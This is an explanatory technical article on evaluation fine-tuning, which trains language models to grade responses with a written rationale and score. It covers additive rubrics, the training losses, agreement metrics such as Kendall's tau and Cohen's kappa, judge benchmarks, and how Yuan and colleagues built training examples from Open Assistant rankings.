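# Evaluation fine-tuning: training a language model to score a response and explain the score

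## What is evaluation fine-tuning, and what does one training example look like?

Evaluation fine-tuning (EFT) trains a large language model to grade written responses. Each training example pairs a prompt with the assessment the model should produce. The prompt contains a question, a response to it and the grading criteria. The assessment explains the grade and then states it as a number. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) named the method, although other groups had trained models in much the same way during 2023. Developers use such models to compare AI systems, select training data and supply the reward when training other models.

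### Grading without an answer key

A program cannot check a cover letter or gardening advice the way it checks a sum, because many different responses would be good. For a long time, researchers instead counted the words a response shared with a reference answer. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives an example where this fails. Models were asked how many albums a band with two albums would have made if it had produced two more. One correctly answered "4", and another wrote "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" and stopped. Compared with a reference answer in full sentences, "4" scored zero on ROUGE-1 and BLEU, two standard measures of word overlap, while the unfinished sentence scored 0.30 and 0.52 respectively.

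Any human reader would correct that immediately, but human reading is slow and expensive. For *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) had three annotators label every item in the test set for their automated grader. They dropped items on which the annotators disagreed too much, leaving about 1,000 of roughly 2,500.

The usual substitute is another language model, called a *judge*, which receives a response and writes an assessment of it as text. A capable model can do this without special training. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), for instance, uses DeepSeek V4 Flash as the judge and instructs it to write a rationale of a sentence or two and then give scores from 0 to 5. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) cites evidence that frontier models without special training rival graders that developers have trained on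 preference data.

Prompted judges are inconsistent, though. One German test question in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) is about which kind of dragon nests on a fictional coast. The system being tested named the right dragon in a sentence that echoed the question. A human reviewer gave the answer 4, but the judge gave it 1, the lowest mark, apparently because the extra wording triggered its check for contradictions.

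Weaker models have more basic problems. When Yuan and colleagues used a Llama 2 model trained only on ordinary instructions, it did not always format its score as required, and its scores tended to be 4, which did not help tell responses apart. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, had to rerun models that had not been trained to evaluate until they produced a readable score. Paying for a stronger model creates other problems. According to Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, using GPT-4 to grade 1,000 items for four models in four sizes each could cost over $2,000, and the provider could change the model at any time, so nobody could repeat the measurement.

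EFT is meant to produce steadier grading from a model that its user controls. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and found that their agreement with the larger model rose substantially. The training makes a model agree more with whoever supplied the grades, which does not mean that those grades were good.

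Judges work in two formats. In *pointwise scoring*, the judge scores a single response. In *pairwise comparison*, it is given two responses and picks the better one. Kim and colleagues observed while building Prometheus that pointwise scoring is harder because the judge has no other response to compare against. It is also more convenient, because nobody has to find a second response, and it saves more work as the number of responses grows. Eight responses need eight pointwise judgements, but comparing every pair takes 28. EFT, as Yuan and colleagues use the term, is pointwise.

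### One example in full

Suppose a user asks why the lower leaves of their tomato plants are turning yellow and what to do about it, and receives this response:

> Usually it's too much water or too little nitrogen. Mine did the same last July and picked up within two weeks of feeding. If the soil is wet, water less.

The question and the response are invented, but the grading scheme is from Yuan and colleagues. Their evaluation prompt opens with a *rubric*, the list of criteria for the grade. The rubric is additive, meaning the judge starts at zero and adds a point for each criterion the response meets, up to five. The right-hand column below shows how the tomato response does and is not part of the prompt.

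| Point | Criterion (paraphrased) | The tomato response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The response is on topic and offers some information, even if it has gaps or digressions | Earned: it names two causes |
| 2 | It deals with a large part of the question, though it may not settle it | Earned: it covers cause and remedy |
| 3 | It gives a useful answer to the basics, whether it reads like an AI assistant or like a blog post | Earned: the user can act on it |
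| 4 | It is plainly written as an AI assistant would write, and is direct, thorough, organised and helpful, with only small flaws | Not earned: it leans on the writer's own garden and does not explain what to feed |
| 5 | It fits the question perfectly, wastes nothing, and shows expertise and insight | Not earned |

The user's question and the response follow the rubric, with tags marking where the response begins and ends. The next instructions are to justify the total in at most 100 words and to finish with the word "Score", a colon and the number. The prompt ends with a reminder to assess from an AI assistant's point of view and to use knowledge from web search where necessary. The judge could not search the web; the phrase was left over from an earlier prompt.

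All of that is input. The target, which the model should learn to write, might run like this:

> The response is relevant and names two common causes of yellowing, overwatering and a lack of nitrogen, with a simple remedy for the first. That answers the basic question usefully. However, it relies on the writer's own gardening experience, which an AI assistant does not have, and it does not explain how to recognise a nitrogen shortage or what to feed the plants. It earns the first three points but not the fourth.
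>
> Score: 3

The text before the score is the *rationale*. For their own examples, Yuan and colleagues had a model write the rationales and scores, then kept those whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as human annotators had.

Read literally, the fourth criterion limits an expert's excellent forum post to three points because the post does not sound like an AI assistant. A model trained on this rubric learns to score quality and assistant-like style together, and the final score does not separate them.

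The additive form also brought the judge's scores much closer to human preferences. Yuan and colleagues had first tried an older prompt with much the same criteria, which asked the judge to choose one of five descriptions. They gave both prompts to the same model, before any EFT, and measured how often its scores ranked two responses in the order humans preferred. The figure was 65.1% with the additive rubric and 26.6% with the multiple-choice prompt. They think the additive rubric works better because it breaks the task into smaller questions, while the multiple-choice prompt requires a single overall judgment. They tested only one model, from the Llama 2 generation, so the gap may be different for newer models.

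Other groups fill the prompt differently. An example in Prometheus has four inputs, which Kim and colleagues later wrote, in *Prometheus 2*, as a function:

$$f:(i, r, a, e) \mapsto (v, s), \qquad s \in \{1,2,3,4,5\}$$

Here *i* is the instruction, *r* the response, *e* the rubric, *v* the written feedback and *s* the score. This format adds *a*, a *reference answer* that would earn a 5, so that the judge can compare the response with it instead of having to solve the task. The rubric also changes from example to example, whereas Yuan and colleagues used one rubric throughout. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, instead left the criteria out of the training prompt for their judge, Auto-J, because the model often just paraphrased them when they were included. Without them, it had to learn the criteria from the judgements it was trained to write.

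Prometheus and EFT both put the rationale before the score. A language model produces text from left to right, so the score can depend on the written rationale only if the rationale comes first. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which writing the feedback first brought a judge's scores closer to human ones.

### How the model learns from it

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training of an existing model to reproduce given target texts. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *cross-entropy loss* for a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really does come next in the target. If the model gives "3" a probability of 0.5 at the end of the tomato example, the loss on that token is 0.69; if it gives "3" only 0.05,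 the loss is 3.0. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to reduce the sum over the whole target:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\,(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

In this formula, *x* is the evaluation prompt and *y*ₜ is the *t*-th of the *T* tokens that make up the rationale and the score. The model conditions on the prompt but isn't trained to predict it. Practitioners call this masking the prompt, and the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter describes it as the normal practice for training on instructions and responses. As Sebastian Raschka points out, the mask removes tokens from the loss and not from the model's input, so the judge still receives the full rubric, question and response. Masking is particularly useful in EFT because many prompts contain poor responses, and a loss over the whole sequence would train the model to write those too. Yuan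 and colleagues and Li and colleagues both computed the loss on the target alone.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) learns from pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. SFT can only raise the probability of a good output, while DPO also uses the bad one: its loss falls as the preferred output *y*₊ becomes more likely relative to the rejected output *y*₋. It measures both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, which discourages the model from drifting far from where it began:

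$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The two outputs can be two answers to a user. Yuan and colleagues, for example, paired the answer that their judge scored highest with the one it scored lowest. The outputs can also be a sound judgement and a faulty judgement of the same answer, in which case DPO trains the judge.

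*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model without target texts. The model writes outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. A common variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several outputs for one prompt and rates each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Like DPO, RL can train the judge itself, with higher rewards for scores closer to the right one, or it can train another model, with the judge's score as the reward. Liu and colleagues did both. After SFT alone, their judges still produced malformed output, such as text that never stopped, 5 to 10% of the time. RL cut that to less than 1%, and they attribute most of the judges' improvement from RL to this reduction.

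### A written verdict or a bare number

In the best-known use of RL on language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a *reward model*, and a conventional reward model writes nothing. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) sets out the standard design. Developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*), for a response *y* to a prompt *x*. They then train it on pairs in which people preferred one response to the other:

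$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

This loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward would leave the loss unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning by itself. A judge's score of 3 is meaningful because it refers to a rubric, and the rationale lists the points that the response missed. A reader who disagrees with the score can dispute those points, although a plausible rationale doesn't prove that the score depended on it. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also criticizes the conventional design because the new layer's task differs from the one the model originally trained on, and because the model's ability to write goes largely unused. A judge avoids both problems because it keeps the original output layer and loss.

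Bare numbers have some advantages. They take one pass through the network, whereas a judge has to generate its rationale token by token. They also vary continuously, while the additive rubric allows only six values and so produces many ties. *RRC* (2026) compares the two approaches directly by training a reward model of each kind from the same three-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference data. The one that generates text was much better at ranking responses, but most of its lead disappeared when its scores were used as the reward in RL. Larger models might behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that the better ranker is also the better source of rewards.

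Some designs combine the two. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one model generates reasoning about the response, and a second takes that reasoning as input and returns a real number.

### Where the name comes from

The practice took shape over a few months of 2023. In May, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INSTRUCTSCORE*, trained a LLaMA model to list the errors in a piece of text, such as a translation, with an explanation and a severity for each. The score was calculated from that list, at minus five for each major error and minus one for each minor one, rather than chosen by the model. PandaLM followed in June. It compared two responses and gave its decision before its explanation, as *JudgeBench* (2024) notes. JudgeLM, Auto-J and Prometheus came out in October. JudgeLM scores two answers and then gives its reasons, which is the reverse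 of EFT. Zhu and colleagues chose that order for speed, because a user who only wants the scores can stop there. Auto-J handles both single responses and pairs. Prometheus writes feedback on one response and then scores it, so it already does EFT without using the name.

The term "evaluation fine-tuning" dates from January 2024, when Yuan, who had also worked on Auto-J, and colleagues used it to label a dataset. They called their examples of following instructions "instruction fine-tuning data" and their examples of grading "evaluation fine-tuning data". They trained a single model on both, so that it could answer users and also grade its own answers. Combining the two was less usual, since earlier judge models were trained only to grade.

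Other papers use different terms, such as Kim and colleagues' "evaluator LM". "Generative reward model" is common in work on RL. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes such a model as one that writes a critique and then an outcome, usually with training that checks only whether the outcome is correct. Liu and colleagues compare "reasoning judges", which learn from a stronger model's full chain of thought as well as its score, with judges that learn to output only the score. These terms overlap, but they do not all imply the same training data. An EFT example in the original sense includes the rationale word for word, while many generative reward models train only on the correct verdict.

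## How is a judge's accuracy measured against human or reference ratings?

To check whether training worked, developers run the judge on responses that already have *reference ratings* (scores or rankings from a source they trust) and measure how closely its ratings match. A judge can put responses in the same order as the reference ratings but still score them too high or too low. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested 33 judge set-ups built on general-purpose models. The judges scored AI responses to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a worker could use the response without edits. Twenty-five set-ups ordered pairs of responses the same way as experienced workers at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the share of responses rated usable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9% depending on the judge, while the workers rated 61.1% usable.

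### Measures of order

*Pairwise accuracy* is the share of response pairs that the judge puts in the same order as the reference ratings. Pairs on which the reference ratings tie drop out. Of the *N* pairs that remain, suppose the judge agrees with the reference order on *n*₊, reverses it on *n*₋ and gives equal scores on *n*₀. Researchers treat those equal scores in three ways:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{strict}}=\frac{n_+}{N},\qquad \text{acc}_{\text{half}}=\frac{n_+ + \tfrac{1}{2}n_0}{N},\qquad \text{acc}_{\text{decided}}=\frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

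Suppose humans rank A over B over C, and the judge scores them 4, 4 and 2. The judge correctly puts A and B above C but ties A with B. Its pairwise accuracy is 2/3 if a tie counts as an error, 5/6 if it earns half credit, and 1 if ties are excluded.

A judge that can only give whole numbers from 0 to 5 ties often, so the rule for counting ties matters a good deal. One of Lyu and Thompson's judges, Llama-3.3-70B, gave nearly everything the same score and separated only 5.1% of the pairs. It was right on 63.1% of those, but its accuracy over all pairs was 50.7% with half credit for ties. The tie rule may also explain why Yuan and colleagues measured only 26.6% accuracy for their multiple-choice prompt. Random guessing would get 50%, so many pairs probably tied and were counted as errors.

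Pairwise accuracy counts every misranking equally, however far apart the two responses are in quality. Ranking a good answer above an excellent one lowers accuracy as much as ranking a useless answer above the excellent one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this measure is too coarse for choosing a training reward, because different errors affect training differently.

*Exact match of the full ordering* is the share of prompts for which the judge reproduces the whole reference ranking. It is much stricter than pairwise accuracy, and Yuan and colleagues report both. Random guessing puts four responses in the right order once in 24 tries on average, and swapping two neighbours counts as a failure just as a complete reversal does. The judge that gave 4, 4 and 2 fails because of the tie, unless the researchers accept any ranking consistent with the scores.

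*Kendall's tau* subtracts the reversed pairs from the agreeing ones. The version called tau-a divides by the number of pairs, while tau-b makes the denominator smaller when there are ties:

$$\tau_a=\frac{n_+-n_-}{N},\qquad \tau_b=\frac{n_+-n_-}{\sqrt{(N-t_x)(N-t_y)}}$$

Here *N* is the total number of pairs, *t*ₓ is the number tied in the reference ratings, and *t*ᵧ is the number tied in the judge's scores. For the scores 4, 4 and 2, tau-a is 2/3, or 0.67, and tau-b is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. If a paper reports only "Kendall's tau", the reader can't tell which one it used.

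Without ties, tau and pairwise accuracy carry the same information. Every pair that does not agree is then a reversal, so *n*₋ = *N* − *n*₊, and

$$\tau=\frac{n_+-(N-n_+)}{N}=2\,\frac{n_+}{N}-1=2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

An accuracy of 75% therefore corresponds to a tau of 0.5. If the judge's ratings have ties but the reference ratings do not, the formula still holds between tau-a and accuracy when each tie gets half credit. An accuracy of 5/6 then gives a tau-a of 2 × 5/6 − 1 = 2/3.

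*Spearman's correlation* is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the scores. Tied responses share the average of their ranks, so the judge's ranks for A, B and C are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and the correlation is 0.87. Moving a response from first place to last lowers Spearman's correlation more than swapping two neighbours. Like tau, it depends only on the order of the scores.

A judge's correlation with reference ratings also depends on which responses are included. If researchers pool answers to many prompts, a judge can get a decent correlation by scoring answers lower on prompts that tend to draw worse ones. It may still be unable to tell apart two answers to the same prompt, which it must do to choose between them.

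### Measures of level

*Pearson's correlation* works on the scores themselves. With reference ratings *x*ᵢ, judge's scores *y*ᵢ and means x̄ and ȳ, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Pearson's correlation, unlike the rank measures, depends on the spacing between scores. But the formula subtracts each side's mean and divides by its spread, so adding a point to every score changes nothing. Suppose the reference ratings are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 2, 3, 4 and 5. Pearson's correlation is 1, and so are Spearman's, Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy, although none of the judge's scores match the reference. If the pass mark is 4, the judge passes two responses when only one should pass.

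*Mean absolute error* does register the shift:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-x_i|$$

The mean absolute error is 1 in this example. The absolute value removes the direction of the error, so researchers who want to know whether a judge is harsh or lenient also report the *mean bias*, which is the same average with the signs left in. Mean squared error gives extra weight to large errors. All of these measures can make a judge look better than it is if it gives every response a 4 and most responses in the test set deserve a 4.

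A judge with a small mean bias can still get the pass rate wrong. Lyu and Thompson's least biased judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored responses only 0.12 points higher than the workers did on average. But its scores clustered near the pass mark, and its pass rate was 17.3 percentage points higher than the workers'.

The simplest measure of how closely a judge's scores match human or reference scores is *exact agreement*, the share of responses on which the two scores are identical. It depends heavily on how fine the scale is, so some researchers also report how often the scores fall within a set tolerance of each other. *SedarEval* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both. Its best trained judge gave exactly the human score 66.4% of the time and came within the tolerance 85.4% of the time, with a Pearson correlation of 0.83.

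Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, and *Cohen's kappa* subtracts that luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected from two raters who score independently, each using every score as often as they really did, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If 90% of responses deserve a pass and a judge passes all of them, agreement is 90%, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90%, so kappa is 0. In a more typical case, from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and human raters gave the same yes-or-no label 86.7% of the time and kappa was 0.71, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. Because kappa depends on the mix of scores, values from test sets with very different mixes are hard to compare.

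Plain kappa counts a one-point miss the same as a four-point miss. In the shifted example it is −0.23, which is below chance, because the judge never matches the reference exactly, while independent raters with those scores would agree 3 times in 16. *Quadratic-weighted kappa* is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference to the one expected by chance. Here it is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71, which is a fairer description of a judge that always scores one point too high. On a five-level score in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge matched the human label exactly only 66.7% of the time, but the weighted kappa was 0.84.

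### Where the reference ratings come from

Human scores are the most direct check on a pointwise judge, because they test whether its scores are too high or too low as well as whether it ranks responses correctly. They are also slow to collect, and some people mark more harshly than others. Human preferences are easier to collect. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took 16,038 votes by 6,120 people from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, for the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. A vote only records which answer someone liked better, so if both answers were terrible, a judge that gives the preferred one 5 and the other 4 still agrees with the vote.

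A stronger model can supply reference scores cheaply and in any quantity. Feedback Bench, the test set that accompanied Prometheus, uses scores from GPT-4. Agreement with such scores measures how closely the judge imitates the stronger model, so the judge loses credit when it is right and the stronger model is wrong.

For some questions, a program can check the answer. *JudgeBench* uses such questions because hurried crowd workers are poor at checking difficult mathematics or code and may prefer whichever answer is longer or sounds more plausible. It samples several answers to each question from GPT-4o and pairs a correct one with an incorrect one. Because both come from the same model, their style reveals little about which is correct. Program-checked labels are the hardest to dispute, but they only cover correctness. A model can also reach the right answer by luck, which is partly why Frick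 and colleagues generally dropped questions that a model got right less than 10% of the time.

### When human raters disagree

If the reference ratings contain errors, even a perfect judge scores below 100%. For example, if 20% of the preference labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect judge scores 80%. A judge that is right on a share *a* of the pairs scores 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *a*), provided its mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels. A judge that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 74%, and one that is right 70% of the time scores 62%, so the measured gap between them is 12 points instead of 20.

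Disagreement on that scale is common. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In one, six people had scored 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code, from 0 to 4. All six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the messages for describing the change, and to 21% for explaining the reason for it. On nearly half of the messages, the scores were at least two points apart. Agreement was lower in another set, in which each piece of code had nine ratings for readability. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters, was 0.23.

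Researchers usually treat the median human rating as the truth, then compare the judge's agreement with it to the humans' agreement with one another. He et al. point out that this favours the judge, because only the judge is compared with the median, which is steadier than any one person's scores. They therefore removed each human in turn and compared that person with the median of the others. By this standard, the best judges from the three original studies did worse than the humans overall. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on those judges.

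Earlier work found that judges seem to beat humans on the items that humans dispute most. Part of this apparent advantage comes from selecting items because these particular raters disagreed on them, which guarantees low agreement among the raters, while the judge's scores play no part in the selection. When He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place, that human also appeared to beat the others, which reproduced GPT-4-turbo's apparent lead at rating the content of disputed code summaries.

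Some disagreement isn't error, because an item can have more than one correct rating depending on how the rater reads the instructions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives examples, including some on helpfulness and toxicity. Hiring more raters won't produce a single right answer for these items.

A judge can also disagree with human ratings for reasons other than noise in those ratings. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine raters agreed almost perfectly, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so a large gap between a judge and those raters must come mostly from the judge. Random noise also lowers correlations without changing the average rating. Lyu and Thompson had only one rating per response, which limits how high any judge's correlation could go but does not explain why Claude Opus 4.7 scored 3.23 points below the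 workers on average.

### What the main test sets contain

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) replaced an earlier benchmark, on which models already scored close to the maximum according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) tests whether a judge prefers substance to style. Both use ordered responses, as do JudgeBench and PPE. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu et al., 2026) is unusual in testing pointwise scores directly.

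| Test set | Contents | Reference ratings | What counts as a success | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, most with one good and three bad responses | Programs, people and language models, depending on the subject | The good response comes out best of the four | 25% |
| *JudgeBench* | 350 pairs | Checkable answers | The correct response wins when the judge compares the pair in both orders | 25% |
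| PPE | 16,038 pairs, and 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each | Human votes for the pairs, checkable answers for the rest | The preferred or correct response wins | 50% on pairs |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts with three good and three bad responses each | Checkable answers and human checks | A good response scores strictly higher than a bad one, in nine comparisons per prompt | 50% |
| RealMath-Eval | 224 exam answers by high-school students | Expert marks | The score is equal or close to the expert's | Depends on the marks |

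Malik and colleagues report that a conventional reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored highest on RewardBench 2, with 84.1. LMUnit, a trained judge, scored 82.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was only prompted, scored 79.5. The hardest part was checking whether responses followed precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", where even Skywork-Reward-V2 scored only 66.3. Malik and colleagues asked each judge both to pick the best of four responses and to rate each response separately, then reported whichever method worked better, so a high score doesn't show that a model is good at rating responses separately.

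The final score is an unweighted average over six subjects, so the smallest, Ties, with 102 prompts, counts as much as the largest, with 495. Ties contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and averages over three runs, so its results are not comparable with the published table.

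When a judge compares two responses, its choice often depends on which one comes first. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this for Llama-3.1-8B on JudgeBench. The model was right on 67.4% of the pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other, but on only 32.3% in both. JudgeBench counts a pair as correct if the judge chooses correctly in both orders, or chooses correctly in one and calls a tie in the other. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) averages the accuracy of the two orders instead, which would give the same model about 55%. A judge that always picks the first response gets 0% under JudgeBench's rule and 50% under the averaging rule.

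Some models trained as judges have scored very low on JudgeBench: PandaLM got 13.1%, the largest JudgeLM 35.7%, Auto-J 36.6% and the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 34.9%. GPT-4o, with no special training as a judge, got 56.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, reached 80.9% at its highest setting. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results are better evidence of the value of reasoning than of how well today's best models judge.

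A pointwise judge scores each response separately, so the order of the responses doesn't affect its scores, but it can give two responses the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues trained pointwise and pairwise versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge. On JudgeBench, the pointwise version tied on 8.0% of the pairs and was right on 57.7%. The best pairwise version changed its verdict on 26.0% of the pairs when the order changed, and was right in both orders on 45.4%. With 70 billion parameters, the two formats were equally accurate, at 60.0%.

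PPE scores judges separately on human preferences and on checkable answers. On preferences, Whitehouse and colleagues report 65.9% for Llama-3.3-70B and 68.0% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. On checkable answers, the same two models got 65.7% and 76.5%. Noise in the human votes could explain the smaller gap on preferences, but better reasoning may also simply help less with matters of taste. PPE also compares the judge's ranking of the 20 models that wrote the responses with the human ranking, using Spearman's and Kendall's correlations. A judge can do well on this measure and still get many individual responses wrong, because errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

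RM-Bench includes each response in three styles: short, long, and long with headings and other formatting. Its "easy" accuracy covers pairs where the good response has the fancier style, "normal" covers pairs with equal styles, and "hard" covers pairs where the bad response is fancier. On a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer, 4.47 to a copy that said "entanglement" instead of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer wrong answer. A judge with whole-number scores would probably tie the first two, which the strict rule would count as an error. One of the best reward models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024 got only 46.6% on the hard cases, worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1 later reached 88.6% on the whole benchmark.

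In RealMath-Eval, the judge marks answers to exam questions using each question's rubric. Mao and colleagues report exact agreement, mean squared error and the share of answers on which the judge was off by at least two points.

| Marker | Exact agreement | Mean squared error | Off by two points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human marker (50 answers) | 82.0% | 0.18 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 2.67 | 26.3% |
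| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 2.96 | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 5.28 | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 7.57 | 48.7% |

The human comparison uses only one person and 50 answers, but the difference is too large for the small sample to matter much. Mao and colleagues also had language models write 224 answers to the same questions in the style of students. Gemini 3 Pro gave exactly the same mark as the expert on 67.6% of these. The judges were less accurate on real students' answers, so a test set made only of AI-written answers, as most are, can overstate a judge's accuracy on human writing.

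### Correcting a judge's estimate with a few human labels

If a judge's errors are predictable, researchers can measure them on a small sample that humans have also labelled and then adjust the overall result. Take a judge that accepts or rejects each response. Let θ be the true share of acceptable responses, *p* the share that the judge accepts, *q*₁ the share of good responses that it accepts and *q*₀ the share of bad ones that it rejects. The judge's total includes the good responses that it accepts and the bad ones that it lets through, and solving for θ gives the correction:

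$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

If the judge accepts 60% of all responses, and the human labels show that it accepts 90% of the good ones (*q*₁) and rejects 60% of the bad ones (*q*₀), the true share of good responses is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction of this kind with confidence intervals, and a method for dividing the human labelling between types of response. The estimate is unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is then close to zero and a small error in either rate can change the result greatly.

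*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the division. It takes the judge's acceptance rate on a large set and subtracts the judge's average error on the *m* responses that have human labels *Y*ⱼ as well as the judge's labels Ŷⱼ:

$$\hat{\theta}=\hat{p}-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j-Y_j)$$

The same subtraction works for an average score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the estimate is right on average for any sample size and gives its variance, which can be used to calculate how much the judge helps. Suppose the judge just described labels 10,000 responses and humans label another 100. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The 100 human labels alone give the same standard error, so the judge adds nothing in this basic form. A judge that is right on 95% of both good and bad responses would reduce the error to 2.3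 points, about the same as using 460 human labels alone.

Lyu and Thompson recalibrated their judges on human ratings, which removed most of the mean bias. However, the adjusted scores still explained no more than 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Combining judge scores with human labels made the study's estimates only slightly more precise.

The human labels also have to cover responses from the model being evaluated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the labelled sample is small, and that using one correction for several models is risky because the judge's error rates may differ between them. For example, if a judge is more lenient towards one model's polished style, a correction based on a plainer model's answers will not remove that advantage.

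## How are training examples built from human rankings?

An EFT example needs a rationale and a score, and few people write either. Many more have ranked several responses to the same prompt by preference, and Yuan and colleagues turned such rankings into EFT examples without further human annotation.

### The human rankings

The rankings come from Open Assistant, a volunteer project that collected conversations for training chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people contributed to 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Volunteers wrote nearly all the messages, some asking questions and others answering as the assistant. Other volunteers then read two or more answers to the same message and ranked them. Under the guidelines, they were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, mark down answers that lacked necessary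 warnings, and ignore length.

The project asked for three rankings of each set of answers and merged them with a voting rule called ranked pairs. For each pair of answers, the rule counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts these pairwise results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. Suppose two people rank A over B over C, and a third ranks B over A over C. Everyone prefers A to C and B to C, and two out of three prefer A to B, so the merged order is A, B, C. That order doesn't record the disagreement about first place, so a judge that ranks B over A, as the third person did, will look wrong.

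*Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) points out that the project did not report how often the volunteers agreed. The rankings also do not measure absolute quality. Volunteers could mark every answer in a set as factually incorrect, and the least bad one would still rank first. The dataset includes separate five-point ratings for qualities such as creativity and politeness, but these do not follow the additive rubric or come with rationales.

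### From a ranking to a training example

Yuan and colleagues first needed a model that could write judgements. They took the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which had only learned to continue text, and tuned it on 3,200 examples from Open Assistant. Each example paired the English opening message of a conversation with the top-ranked human answer to it, and none showed the model how to grade.

Yuan and colleagues then put the ranked responses to other prompts into the additive rubric's template, and the tuned model wrote a rationale and a score for each. They added the judgements to the dataset if the scores put the responses in the same order as the human ranking, and discarded them otherwise. This is a form of *rejection sampling*, which means generating outputs and keeping only those that pass a check.

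Many of the judgements had a score of 4, so Yuan and colleagues also dropped some of those. That left 1,630 training examples and 541 test examples. With an average of 2.85 ranked responses per prompt, the test examples cover only about 190 prompts.

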